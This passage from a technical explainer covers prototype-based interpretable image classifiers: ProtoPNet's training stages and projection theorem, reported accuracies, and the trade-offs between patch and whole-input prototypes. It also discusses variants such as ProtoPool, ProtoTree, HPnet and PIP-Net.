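While the network learns its latent space, Chen and colleagues hold the final weights at their starting values, 1 for a prototype's own class and −0.5 for every other. If the weights were free, training could turn a sparrow prototype into evidence for a gull, much as the prototype that decodes to a 2 counted mainly toward the digit 7. Fixing the weights ensures that each prototype supports the species it is assigned to.

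The paper's reason for the negative weight is that a patch too close to another species' prototype should lower the probability of the correct species. But a weight of zero would also do this. Let $S_k$ be the sum of the ten scores for class $k$ and $T$ the sum of all 2,000 scores. The total for class $k$ is then

$$v_k = S_k - 0.5\,(T - S_k) = 1.5\,S_k - 0.5\,T$$

Weighting a class's own prototypes by 1 and other classes' prototypes by −0.5 produces the same softmax probabilities, and therefore the same cross-entropy, as weights of 1.5 and 0. Switching from one set of weights to the other changes every class's score by the same amount, which doesn't affect softmax. With either set, a patch close to the wrong species' prototype is penalized because it raises that species' score.

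The −0.5 weight makes the scoring sheets harder to read. If each of the 1,990 prototypes from other species scored only 0.1, together they would subtract 99.5 points from a species' total, far more than a good match on the head adds.

### Stage two: projection

Gradient descent can leave a prototype anywhere in the latent space, including at a point that matches no image. Projection replaces it with the nearest latent patch from the training images of its own class:

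$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z \in Z_j} \|z - p_j\|$$

where $Z_j$ contains every latent patch of every training image in that class. If a species has 30 training photographs, the search covers 30 × 49 = 1,470 patches. Chen and colleagues point out that this has the same time complexity as running the images through an ordinary convolutional layer followed by pooling.

In *ProtoPNet*, the code package by Chen, Li and colleagues, gradient descent uses an augmented training set containing altered copies of the photographs. Projection searches only the original photographs, cropped to the bird, so users see a normal picture instead of a skewed or rotated copy.

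After projection, each prototype that the network compares with new images is exactly the latent vector at one cell of the displayed photograph's feature map, unlike in KMEx. But that cell's receptive field may cover much of the photograph, so it remains unclear which pixels to show as the prototype.

Without a decoder, the encoder doesn't have to store details that are needed only to redraw the image. A builder can also start from a large pretrained network without training a second network to reverse it. The drawback is that a ProtoPNet prototype can only be something that appears in a training photograph, whereas a decoder could draw an intermediate form between two birds.

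### Stage three: the final layer

The third stage keeps the encoder and the prototypes fixed and adjusts only the final weights $w_{kj}$, by minimizing

$$\text{cross-entropy} + \lambda \sum_{k}\ \sum_{j:\,p_j \notin P_k} |w_{kj}|$$

The second term penalizes every non-zero weight between a prototype and a class other than its own. With 200 species and 2,000 prototypes, there are 398,000 such weights, all starting at −0.5. The penalty pushes them towards zero, which reduces a species' scoring sheet from 2,000 rows to about ten. Chen and colleagues want to avoid explanations such as "this bird belongs to one species because it does not look like another". The equation for $v_k$ shows that changing the initial −0.5s to zero and raising the weights of 1 to 1.5 leaves every probability unchanged.

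Optimizing the weights is a convex problem, so any minimum the optimizer finds is a global one. It also lets the weights adapt to the prototypes after projection has moved them, and Chen and colleagues report that accuracy improves further.

Training has to end with a projection, followed by the final-layer stage alone. If a builder resumes gradient descent after projection, the encoder changes and the prototypes are no longer copies of any latent patch.

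### Testing the projection theorem

Projection changes the prototypes after the network has learned to classify with them, so it may change some predictions. Chen and colleagues prove a theorem about when it does not. It concerns an image that the network classified correctly before projection, and it makes three main assumptions about that image:

- Each prototype moves only a short way compared with its distance from the image's closest patch.
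- The same patch is still the closest one after the move.
- The image has a patch fairly near every prototype of its own class.

Under these conditions, the total for the right class falls by at most $\Delta$, and the total for any wrong class rises by at most $\Delta$, where

$$\Delta = m' \log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

Here $m'$ is the number of prototypes per class, and $\delta$, between 0 and 1, appears in the limits on how far the prototypes may move. The predicted class cannot change if its score is at least $2\Delta$ higher than the runner-up's.

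This condition is demanding. The product $(1+\delta)(2-\delta)$ lies between 2 and 2.25, so with ten prototypes per class, $\Delta$ is at least 6.9 and the required lead is at least 13.9. The network must therefore assign the correct species about a million times the probability of the runner-up.

In the paper's examples, the woodpecker's head and wing together contribute 10.89 points at a weight of 1, too few to reach the required lead even against a species that scored zero throughout. The sparrow scores 2.5 points more against its own species' head than against the Brewer's sparrow's, and to reach that lead it would need an advantage of that size on six of its ten prototypes, with ties on the rest. The theorem can cover a photograph with a clear winner, but not a close result between two similar species, where projection is most likely to change the answer.

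The theorem also assumes weights of 1 and 0, although the first projection uses weights of 1 and −0.5. This mismatch is harmless because, by the equation for $v_k$, the negative weights multiply every lead by 1.5. The required lead grows by the same factor, to 20.8, so the theorem covers the same images.

The limits on how far a prototype may move exclude more images. A prototype of the right class may move by at most 41% of its distance from the image's closest patch, whatever the value of $\delta$. For the training image that supplies a new prototype, the move always exceeds this limit, because the prototype moves the full distance to its patch. The theorem may also exclude a new photograph that matched the old prototype very closely, because the prototype may then move only a short distance.

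The weakness comes partly from the proof, since $\Delta$ stays above 6.9 even if the prototypes barely move. The similarity formula gives a better estimate. If no prototype moves by more than 5% of its distance from the image's closest patch, and that patch remains the closest, each squared distance changes by at most about 10% and each score by at most about 0.1. The totals for the right class and the runner-up then change by at most about 1 point each, so a lead of about 2 points is enough to keep the prediction unchanged.

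The published code saves the model before and after each projection, so a builder can also measure the effect directly by counting how many predictions change on held-out images. The effect is not always small. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* lists four later networks that omit projection, mainly on the grounds that it reduces accuracy. Any training patch that such a network displays is again only a neighbour of the prototype the network uses.

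### Accuracy in the original experiments

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with plain networks built on the same encoders. They trained and tested both on bird photographs cropped to the bird and averaged the accuracy over three runs.

| Encoder | Plain network | ProtoPNet | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% | −3.1 |
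| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% | −2.1 |

Adding the prototype layer lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 points and raised it for the two weakest networks. With the best encoder for each design, accuracy was 80.2% with the prototype layer and 82.3% without it, a difference of 2.1 points.

Adding up the class totals of three ProtoPNets, with VGG-19, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 as their encoders, raised accuracy to 84.8%. B-CNN, a strong network without interpretable parts, reached 85.1%, also using bounding boxes to locate the birds. Chen and colleagues argue that the combined model is as interpretable as a single one because it still adds up weighted similarities. The calculation does have the same form, but each species now has 30 prototypes from three latent spaces. Combining several plain networks usually improves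 accuracy too, and the paper's table includes no such combination for comparison.

Single ProtoPNets were 4 to 6 points more accurate on cropped photographs than on full ones. On full photographs, they reached 72.7% with VGG-19, 74.4% with DenseNet-121 and 75.7% with DenseNet-161. Combining these three gave 80.8%, while the best competing network in the table reached 86.5% on full photographs. The cropped results depend on the bounding boxes that come with the bird dataset, and a photograph from a user's phone has no such box.

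On Stanford Cars, ProtoPNet's accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the plain networks'. Three ProtoPNets combined reached 91.4%, compared with 91.3% to 92.8% for the leading networks that Chen and colleagues cite.

These figures may be slightly too high. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* reports that the published code has no validation set, the data normally set aside for making choices during development. The code measures test-set accuracy throughout training and stores it with each saved model. The paper concludes that test accuracy influenced training, but the lines it quotes do not adjust any weights, so the likelier problem is that someone picks the saved model with the best test score. The size of the error is unknown. Later image classifiers in this family also lack a validation set, partly because some reuse the code.

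The paper also reports that its own attempts came close to the original accuracies but did not reproduce them. A separate run in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) reached 78.3% after 30 epochs (passes through the training data). That is within the range of the six ProtoPNets in the table, so the original results are at least plausible.

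### Distance or angle

Prototype networks are hard to train, so small differences between runs are unsurprising. In *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, Moffett, Willard and colleagues describe these networks as highly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. They found that the original ProtoPNet becomes much more robust to these choices if it measures similarity by angle instead of distance.

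A NeurIPS reviewer had already asked why Chen and colleagues chose distance. One drawback is that distance depends on a vector's length as well as its direction. Suppose a prototype is at (0.2, 0.1), one patch is at (0.8, 0.4) and another is at (0.1, 0.2). The first patch has the same proportions as the prototype but is four times as long. Its squared distance from the prototype is 0.45, which gives a score of 1.17. The second patch reverses the proportions, yet its squared distance is only 0.02, which gives a score of 3.93.

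Cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, reverses the ranking, scoring the first patch 1 and the second 0.8. This is preferable if a vector's direction encodes what the patch contains and its length encodes only how strongly the encoder responds to it. If the length carries other useful information, cosine similarity discards it.

*This Looks Like Those* (2023) notes that two later networks, TesNet and Deformable ProtoPNet, give all prototypes the same length and that this can improve accuracy. A classifier with equal-length prototypes can still be trained in the same three stages, but the projection theorem no longer applies as stated, because its bound depends on the logarithmic formula.

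## Choosing between whole inputs and patches

Chen and colleagues define a ProtoPNet prototype as a block of latent cells whose height and width the builder chooses. They set both to one cell, the smallest possible size. Setting them to the full height and width of the grid, the largest possible size, would produce a whole-input prototype. The right size depends on what a single comparison has to capture.

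### A grid of four cells

Suppose an encoder turns a bird photograph into a 2 by 2 grid with two numbers in each cell. A cell that shows a beak holds (1, 0), a cell that shows a wing holds (0, 1), and an empty cell holds (0, 0). In the training photograph, the beak is at the top left, the wing is at the top right, and the bottom row is empty.

A patch network can store the beak and the wing as separate prototypes. A whole-input network can join the four cells and store all eight numbers as one prototype. It can also average the cells first, as ResNet encoders commonly do, and store only the average, (0.25, 0.25). The table shows how each version responds when the photograph changes. The patch scores use the same formula as before, which gives 9.21 for an exact match.

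| Change to the photograph | Patch scores | Squared distance, cells strung together | Squared distance, cells averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak and wing swap places | Both stay at 9.21 | 4 | 0 |
| The whole bird moves down one row | Both stay at 9.21 | 4 | 0 |
| A second wing appears | Both stay at 9.21 | 1 | 0.06 |
| The wing disappears | Wing falls to 0.69 | 1 | 0.06 |

The patch prototypes can detect that a part is missing, but they do not capture where the parts are or how many there are. If every cell covered exactly one spot or one blank area of a die, a network with single-cell prototypes could not distinguish a three from a five. Elhadri and colleagues list among the field's open problems that part-prototype models do not count occurrences or capture relations between the prototypes they detect.

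Concatenating the cells preserves the layout but makes the distance sensitive to position. Moving the bird down one row changes the distance as much as swapping its beak and wing, although only the swap produces an impossible bird. Concatenation therefore suits images in which the object always sits in the same place, such as centred digits. Averaging the cells removes the sensitivity to position but also discards the layout, though it keeps a little information about the count of parts.

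A patch network can recover some information about the count by using more than one score per prototype. Elhadri and colleagues mention IAIA-BL, a network for mammograms, which averages the $k$ highest scores in each activation map. With $k = 2$, the photograph with one wing scores 4.95 against the wing prototype, and the photograph with two wings scores 9.21. IAIA-BL's designers wanted to improve accuracy rather than count parts, but the averaging helps somewhat with both.

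Averaging over every patch can hide a small but decisive part of an image, as *PatchNet* (Radhakrishnan, Durham and colleagues, 2017) shows. PatchNet has no prototypes; it classifies each small patch of an image separately and averages the results. The paper gives an example with two classes: all-black images, and black images with one white quarter. After training, the network gives a white patch a probability of 1 for the second class and a black patch a probability of 1/3. The image with the white quarter then averages (1 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3)/4 = 1/2, which favors neither class even though the network classifies the white patch with certainty. Taking the highest score, as ProtoPNet does, avoids this problem.

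These differences are less sharp in a real encoder because receptive fields are often large. The vector in the beak's cell may also carry information about the wing beside it. Swapping the two parts would then change both vectors, so the patch prototypes' scores would also depend on the layout. This makes the network more accurate, but a user who sees a small box around a beak cannot tell that the wing affected the score.

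### New combinations of familiar parts

Patches have a clear advantage when the parts of an object vary independently. For example, suppose two training photographs of one species are each reduced to a beak cell and a wing cell, with larger numbers for longer parts. Bird P has a short beak and a short wing, [(1, 0), (0, 1)]. Bird Q has a long beak and a long wing, [(2, 0), (0, 2)]. A new photograph shows a bird with a short beak and a long wing, [(1, 0), (0, 2)].

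A patch network that has stored all four parts matches the new bird's beak to P's and its wing to Q's exactly. The four scores add up to 19.8, the same total as for P or Q. In a network with two whole-input prototypes, the new bird is at squared distance 1 from both, and its scores add up to 1.4, compared with 9.6 for P or Q. This network would need a third prototype with the new bird's combination of parts to match it exactly.

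The number of possible whole objects grows quickly with the number of parts. If an object has four parts and each comes in five variants, 20 patch prototypes cover every variant of every part, while matching every whole object exactly takes $5^4 = 625$ whole-input prototypes. A whole-input network can use far fewer if its encoder ignores differences that don't matter for the class, but then it can't show the user a match for each part.

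Free recombination is a drawback when the class depends on the combination of parts. Suppose birds whose beak and wing are both short or both long belong to one species, and the two mixed types belong to another. With the four patch prototypes above, no weights in the final layer can separate the species. For each prototype, the scores of P and Q add up to the same total as the scores of the two mixed birds. Any weighting that favours the first species for both P and Q must therefore also favour it for at least one mixed bird. Four whole-input prototypes, one for each combination, separate the species easily. The same problem would arise in checking whether two shoes in a picture form a pair.

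### ProtoVAE against ProtoPNet

Gautam and colleagues compared the two designs directly. They modified ProtoPNet's published code to match the small encoders and number of prototypes per class in their own ProtoVAE, then averaged accuracy over four runs.

| Dataset | ProtoPNet (patches) | ProtoVAE (whole inputs) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.7% | 99.4% | 4.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.4% | 91.9% | 6.5 |
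| CIFAR-10 | 67.8% | 84.6% | 16.8 |
| QuickDraw | 58.7% | 87.5% | 28.8 |
| SVHN | 88.6% | 92.2% | 3.6 |

The unit of comparison can't fully explain these large differences. On QuickDraw, ProtoPNet falls 28 points short of an ordinary network with the same encoder, a far larger shortfall than on cropped bird photographs. Something about the small QuickDraw images, or about how Gautam and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on them, caused the larger shortfall.

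They blame projection, because they think the training data contain too few good representatives of each class. But projection is a separate choice from prototype size. A builder could project whole-input prototypes, or leave patch prototypes where gradient descent put them.

On the doodles, ProtoPNet took all ten of its "lion" prototypes from two training images, five from each, and one of those images was uninformative. For a drawing of an apple, the three closest prototypes all belonged to "lion". Gautam and colleagues suggest that ProtoPNet made this mistake because patches lack context. That may be part of the reason, but ten prototypes drawn from two images would represent lions badly whatever the size of the patches.

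Two features of the set-up also favour ProtoVAE. First, the ProtoPNet runs used the learning rates and loss weights that Chen and colleagues had reported as best for photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. ProtoPNet is sensitive to such settings, and the images here measured only 28 or 32 pixels on each side. Second, ProtoVAE's encoder ends in two fully connected layers, which combine information from the entire image. A patch network can't put such layers before its prototypes without losing its grid. In addition, ProtoVAE's designers ran the comparison themselves. The results are good evidence for whole-input prototypes on small pictures with one object each, but weak evidence about patches on large photographs.

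The gap is narrowest on SVHN, where a house number often includes several digits. Gautam and colleagues think this dataset has many representative patches. This is consistent with the grid, since a patch prototype can match its digit anywhere in the picture.

The supplement by Gautam and colleagues also compares the explanations side by side. ProtoPNet shows a patch, which they found readers often need the original photograph to understand. A ProtoVAE prototype is a complete picture that makes sense on its own. For house numbers, ProtoPNet's prototype images contain several digits, so the user has to work out which one is relevant.

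A whole-input network can also give some information about parts. Gautam and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes a similarity score backwards through the encoder to the individual pixels. In the resulting maps, one drawing of a dog resembles an ant prototype in the legs, an apple in the face and a cat in the ears. These maps are finer than ProtoPNet's activation maps, but they depend on the rules chosen for distributing the score, whereas ProtoPNet computes a similarity score at each cell as part of classifying the image.

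### The argument from birds

Patches suit birds better than doodles because birds appear in any pose and at any position, and closely related species share most of their appearance. Chen and colleagues argue that comparing parts allows finer distinctions, because each region of a photograph can match a different prototype. They looked up the image patches closest to three of their prototypes. The patches for one prototype showed the heads of black-footed albatrosses, those for another showed the yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers, and those for the third showed the feet of a gull. The network learned these parts from species labels alone, whereas several rival bird classifiers need people to mark the parts in advance.

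Before neural prototypes, "bag of visual words" models already described an image by the typical patches it contained. They computed the features of each patch with a fixed formula and selected the typical patches in a separate step. ProtoPNet instead learns its features, patches and classifier all for the purpose of classification, which probably explains much of its accuracy.

Accuracy alone is not enough to choose between whole-input and patch prototypes for birds either. Chen and colleagues did not test a whole-input prototype network on birds. KMEx, which uses whole-input prototypes, later came close to the accuracy of single ProtoPNets on them, although the encoders and image preparation may differ.

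The better argument for patches is that they give the user a more specific explanation. If KMEx matches a warbler to another warbler, a birdwatcher can see that the two look alike, but not whether the network relied on the yellow stripe, the bill or the leaves behind the bird. A patch prototype of the stripe points to a feature that the birdwatcher can compare with a field guide. But the explanation can also be wrong in more ways, because the highlighted region has to be the right one.

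### How large a patch should be

Smaller units are not always clearer. Alpherts, Ghebreab and colleagues examined models that judge neighbourhoods from images in *Perceptive Visual Urban Analytics is Not (Yet) Suitable for Municipalities* (2024). Elhadri and colleagues reproduce some of the ProtoPNet prototypes from that work, which represent areas with lower and higher house prices. Each patch is large and covers several elements of the scene.

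If one such patch contained a tree, a parked car and part of a façade, a planner who believed that greenery raises prices would notice the tree, a colleague interested in building quality would notice the façade, and both would feel confirmed. Elhadri and colleagues warn of this confirmation bias. A smaller patch with only the tree would at least be open to disagreement. But it would not make the model sound, because a sharply drawn patch can show a spurious feature just as well as a relevant one. Alpherts and colleagues conclude that such models rely too much on spurious correlations and lack domain knowledge.

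Shrinking the patch can also reduce accuracy. The three versions of PatchNet that Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained to tell normal from fibrocystic cell nuclei show by how much, because their patch size also limits how much of the image the network can use. The images were 128 pixels wide, and VGG-11, an ordinary network, processed each one whole.

| Region that one decision can use | Validation accuracy on cell nuclei |
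|---|---|
| 11 by 11 pixels | 80.8% |
| 17 by 17 pixels | 81.8% |
| 31 by 31 pixels | 83.2% |
| Whole image (VGG-11) | 90.5% |

Nearly tripling the patch width added 2.4 points, and using the whole image added another 7.3. VGG-11, the whole-image model, also has a different architecture, which may account for some of the second gain. Still, much of the useful information for this task seems to lie in how distant parts of the nucleus relate to each other.

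Textures gave the opposite result. With 31-pixel patches, PatchNet distinguished pictures of cracks from pictures of perforated surfaces with 90.0% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for VGG-11. The gap amounts to only 12 pictures in a validation set of 80, but it has a plausible explanation. A perforated surface repeats the same hole many times, so each training image supplies many examples of it, which helps when there are only 160 training images. The same reasoning applies to other repeating patterns.

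Elhadri and colleagues point out that no definition of a visual concept determines how large one should be. A barb is part of a feather, which is part of a wing, which is part of a bird, and each has a name. An ornithologist and a child would probably want different patches, so the builder has to choose the patch size with a particular user in mind.

### Blocks, flexible shapes and mixed scales

ProtoPNet allows prototypes larger than one cell, so a builder can preserve some layout without comparing whole images. In the grid of four cells, a prototype one cell high and two wide could store the beak with the wing to its right. The network slides it over both rows and keeps the best match. The prototype still matches exactly if the bird moves down a row, but the best squared distance rises to 2 if the beak and wing swap places. It is therefore sensitive to the order of the parts but not to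 the bird's row, and neither single cells nor the complete grid can provide both properties.

Such a block is rigid. If the bird lowers its wing to the bottom right while its beak stays at the top left, the best squared distance is 1, even though the species is the same. Deformable ProtoPNet addresses this problem. According to Elhadri and colleagues, it computes offsets from the image and uses them to adjust the position of its prototypes. In the example, an offset of one cell down for the wing would restore the exact match. The farther the pieces can move, the less of the layout the block preserves. With unlimited offsets, it would also match the swapped bird and be no more informative than two separate patches.

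ProtoViT, which uses a vision transformer as its encoder, splits each prototype into smaller sub-prototypes and filters out the irrelevant ones. A prototype of a bird's head could then consist of a bill, an eye and a crown, without the sky that a rectangular patch would include. Elhadri and colleagues cite ProtoViT as an example of a model with many hyperparameters that need careful tuning, which is a drawback of this flexibility.

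Medical findings vary more in size than birds' heads do. In a chest radiograph, the relevant region may be a small area around a nodule or a large one around an enlarged heart. XProtoNet, a network for chest radiographs, uses prototypes of dynamic size and represents the location of each on an occurrence map. This suits images in which the size of a finding is informative, but a large region has the same problem as the house-price patches, because a radiologist can't tell which part of it mattered.

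ProtoPFormer, another transformer model, uses global and local prototypes together. In terms of the grid, the local prototypes would match the beak and wing wherever they were, while a global prototype could detect that they had changed places. The user then has two kinds of evidence, which may conflict. For example, a bird with all the right parts but an unfamiliar pose could score well on the local prototypes and badly on the global ones.

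Elhadri and colleagues list Deformable ProtoPNet, ProtoViT and XProtoNet as ideas for solving open problems. They still recommend further work on prototypes of varied size and shape, and on networks that model the spatial relations between parts. So a builder should not assume that flexible prototypes will improve accuracy or clarity on a new task.

*Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes* (Hase, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduces HPnet, which arranges prototypes in a hierarchy of classes rather than scales. Every prototype is still a single cell. HPnet first classifies an image as a vehicle, an animal, a weapon or another broad class, and then as a specific kind within that class. Each decision has its own prototype layer, with eight prototypes per option. The probability of "ambulance" is the probability of "vehicle" multiplied by the probability of "ambulance"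 among vehicles.

In this arrangement, a wheel can help show that something is a vehicle, even though it can't distinguish an ambulance from a pickup. One ambulance prototype appears to respond to lettering, or just to dark lines on a light background, and it also matches wine bottles and rifles. In a flat network, these matches could cause serious mistakes. HPnet uses the prototype only to choose among vehicles, so the false match may not affect a wine bottle that the network has already classified as an everyday object.

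Hase and colleagues tested HPnet on 15 ImageNet classes and averaged the results of five models. HPnet reached 82.6% accuracy and the plain VGG-16 reached 82.2%, a difference well within the margin of error. However, the prototype networks started from the best VGG-16 model, which had reached 84.9%, so adding the prototypes lowered accuracy by about two points. The flat version scored 81.6% in the main results but 80.7% in the appendix, and only the lower figure would make the advantage of the hierarchy clear.

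HPnet can also place an unfamiliar object in a broad class. It assigned 62.2% of images from kinds it had never seen to the correct broad class, compared with about 17% by chance, though the plain network did equally well. For one forklift, the strongest evidence for "vehicle" was a wheel. A user can accept that evidence without knowing about forklifts, whereas a whole-input prototype of a pickup would have been less convincing.

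### Documents, sentences and phrases

In text, a prototype can be a complete document, a sentence or a phrase. For the restaurant review "The food was wonderful. The service was not good," a document prototype would have to be another mixed review, ideally one that praises the food and criticizes the service. Sentence prototypes could match the two opinions to sentences from different reviews, just as image patches can match the beak of one bird and the wing of another. A phrase prototype might match "good" but leave out the "not" that reverses its meaning.

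ProtoryNet compares a text with its prototypes sentence by sentence and classifies the resulting sequence, called a prototype trajectory. The sequence preserves sentence order, which a patch network would discard by taking the highest score over all positions. A review that moves from disappointment to delight therefore has a different trajectory from one that moves the other way, even if both contain the same sentences.

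Sentences also have clear boundaries. If the encoder processes each sentence separately, the displayed sentence contains everything that influenced its score, which is rarely true of an image patch. But the encoder then lacks the context to resolve "it" in "It was a mistake." An encoder that processes the whole review can resolve the pronoun, but the score then depends on words outside the displayed sentence.

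A real sentence can still make a poor prototype. Elhadri and colleagues cite linguists who require a prototypical sentence to be an affirmative statement in the active voice and indicative mood, with its subject in the nominative case. "The soup arrived cold" meets these conditions, but an encoder may place it close to "Wasn't the soup served cold?", which does not. Hong, who developed ProtoryNet, has called for mathematical versions of such requirements so that training can enforce them. The survey includes few text papers, so there is little evidence on whether users would benefit.

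### A procedure for choosing

The following steps start with the user, because accuracy figures rarely decide between the two units.

1. Write down the sentence that a user has to check. "This wing has the same stripe as that wing" calls for patches. "This digit has the same shape as that digit" calls for whole inputs. If the sentence mentions an arrangement, such as "the mark lies to the left of the beak", single cells are too small, and the builder needs a block, a whole input or a network with both.

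2. Decide whether number or combination determines the class. If it does, a network that passes on only the highest score of each single-cell prototype is a poor choice. Averaging the $k$ highest scores may be enough for counting. Recognizing combinations requires prototypes that contain them.

3. Check how well the images line up. One quick way is to average the training images of a class pixel by pixel. If the result is recognizable, as it would be for centred digits, whole-input prototypes with a decoder are realistic. If the result is a grey smear, the decoder will struggle, and the choice is between patches and a method such as KMEx, which displays real images. Cropping photographs to the object helps in either case.

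4. Count the classes and the ways in which their members vary. With few classes and a handful of typical forms, a user can look through every whole-input prototype. With many classes that differ in small details, patches say more about each decision, though there may be too many of them to look through. If the classes form natural groups, a hierarchy lets the user examine one small choice at a time.

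5. If patches seem right, start with the smallest region that the intended user can name, and enlarge it only if accuracy on held-out images improves enough to justify the loss of clarity. The encoder's receptive field has to be small too, or the experiment will change the size of the displayed patch without changing what the network sees.

6. Train a whole-input baseline even if patches look preferable. KMEx makes this cheap because it reuses an existing encoder. Then edit some held-out images by moving an object, exchanging two of its parts or duplicating one, and record how the class totals change. A network that gives the same answer after an exchange that should matter is using the wrong unit for the task, whatever its accuracy on ordinary photographs.

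## Keeping the prototypes few, distinct and consistent

ProtoPNet uses 2,000 prototypes, ten for each of 200 bird species, and its loss does not penalize repetition. Ten copies of the same sparrow's head would satisfy both the cluster cost, which requires only one close match per image, and the separation cost, which only compares images with prototypes of other species.

Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) measured this repetition in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*. In each photograph, they drew a box around the best match of every prototype of the correct species. Their distinctiveness score is 1 minus the average overlap between pairs of boxes, where overlap is the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover. If two of three boxes coincide and the third lies apart, the overlaps are 1, 0 and 0, and the score is 67%. A ProtoPNet with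 five prototypes per species scored 12%, so its boxes nearly coincided. This ProtoPNet used a vision transformer as its encoder, and in the published examples many of its matches landed outside the bird. The problem may be milder with the original convolutional encoders.

The other common fault is that prototypes show background. In *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021) link this to the large number of prototypes. ProtoPNet's pruning removes only some of the excess, and the ResNet-34 version in their comparison still has 1,655 prototypes.

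### Sharing prototypes between classes

Many bird species have yellow feathers, so several could share one yellow prototype. ProtoPShare takes a trained ProtoPNet and merges prototypes that respond to training images in similar ways. With ResNet-34, it reaches 74.7% accuracy using 400 prototypes, about five points below the 79.5% that ProtoPNet reaches using 1,655.

ProtoPool, the network of Rymarczyk and colleagues, learns during training which species should share a prototype. It has a pool of 202 prototypes and gives each species up to ten slots to fill from that pool. A slot starts as a list of 202 nearly equal probabilities, about 0.005 each, and should end with one probability close to 1. Picking the largest value outright would leave gradient descent nothing to adjust, so the network uses a gradual version called Gumbel-softmax:

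$$y_i = \frac{\exp((q_i + \eta_i)/\tau)}{\sum_m \exp((q_m + \eta_m)/\tau)}$$

Here $q_i$ is the learned value for prototype $i$, $\eta_i$ is random noise and $\tau$ is a temperature. Suppose two prototypes have values of 1 and 0.5 and the noise is zero. At a temperature of 1, they get 62% and 38% of the slot. At 0.1, they get 99.3% and 0.7%. A further penalty keeps two slots of one species from using the same prototype.

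In one example, the prothonotary warbler and Wilson's warbler share four prototypes of yellow feathers, and each has three of its own. Together they need ten prototypes, where separate sets would need 14. Projection can take a shared prototype from a photograph of any species that uses it.

ProtoPool also changes the score to discourage background prototypes. Its focal similarity is a prototype's highest score in the image minus its average score. A sky prototype that scores 4 at all 49 cells has a focal similarity of 0, while a head prototype that scores 4 at one cell and 0.1 at the other 48 has a focal similarity of 3.82. Subtracting the average also penalizes useful features that cover a large area, such as the red plumage of a scarlet tanager.

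Sharing prototypes between species reduces the total number of prototypes, but the score for a single species can still depend on ten of them. If every species uses ten, the average prototype is shared by about ten species, so its picture no longer identifies a species on its own.

ProtoTree also shortens individual explanations. It arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, and each node tests whether one prototype is present in the image. *PIP-Net* reports that ProtoTree uses an average of 8.3 prototypes per prediction. This is close to the minimum, since separating 200 species takes at least seven or eight yes-or-no answers. However, many of the answers may be "no". ProtoTree can classify a bird as a sparrow because the bird lacks red feathers, a long beak and wide wings, though many other species lack these too.

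The table gives Rymarczyk and colleagues' results on CUB-200-2011. The models in two rows use an encoder pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, instead of ImageNet. The table includes TesNet, which does not share prototypes, for comparison.

| Network | Encoder | Prototypes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-34 | 1,655 | 79.5% |
| ProtoPShare | ResNet-34 | 400 | 74.7% |
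| ProtoPool | ResNet-34 | 202 | 80.3% |
| TesNet | ResNet-34 | 2,000 | 82.7% |
| ProtoTree | ResNet-50, iNaturalist | 202 | 82.2% |
| ProtoPool | ResNet-50, iNaturalist | 202 | 85.5% |

ProtoPool matches ProtoPNet with an eighth of the prototypes. The paper's claim that ProtoPool also beats TesNet holds only if ProtoPool uses the iNaturalist encoder and TesNet does not. With the same encoder, TesNet leads by 2.4 points.

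ProtoTree's accuracy seems to depend heavily on the dataset. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) reports that it reached 17.5% on photographs of 102 kinds of flower, compared with 95.6% for an ordinary network.

### One prototype with two meanings

A small set of prototypes is of little use if each one stands for several things. Nauta and colleagues illustrate this with two classes of clip-art pictures. Those in one class contain a sun or a dog, and those in the other contain neither. A person would expect two prototypes, one of a sun and one of a dog.

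A network with ProtoPNet's loss can use one prototype for both suns and dogs, because the encoder can keep the cluster cost low by giving them the same latent vector. Every prediction is then correct, but if projection selects a sun, the explanation for a picture of a dog is "this dog looks like that sun". Reducing the number of prototypes increases this risk.

Nauta and colleagues' PIP-Net therefore learns which patches look alike before it sees any labels. Its encoder produces one number per prototype at each cell of the latent grid, without using prototype vectors or computing distances. Softmax turns each cell's numbers into shares that add up to 1, so a cell might be 90% "dog's ear" and 10% "fence". A prototype's presence score is its highest share anywhere in the grid.

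For the first ten epochs, the network compares two altered versions of each photograph, for example with different colours. The alterations are mild enough that a person would still consider the versions similar. If $z'$ and $z''$ are the shares at the same cell in the two versions, the alignment loss for that cell is

$$-\log(z' \cdot z'')$$

If both versions split the cell evenly between the same two prototypes, the product is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If both assign the whole cell to the same prototype, the loss is 0. Training therefore favours assigning each patch to one prototype and keeping that assignment when the picture changes.

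The loss would also be 0 if every patch in every photograph belonged to a single prototype. A second term prevents this by penalizing prototypes that are missing from a batch of images. It applies tanh to a prototype's total presence in the batch and takes the negative logarithm. The penalty is 0.27 for a total of 1 and only 0.005 for a total of 3, so a rare prototype is penalized only slightly more than a common one such as sky.

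The alignment loss compares a patch only with an altered copy of itself, and the second term only encourages the network to use all its prototypes. Neither term directly requires suns and dogs to have different prototypes, so the method makes the confusion less likely but does not rule it out.

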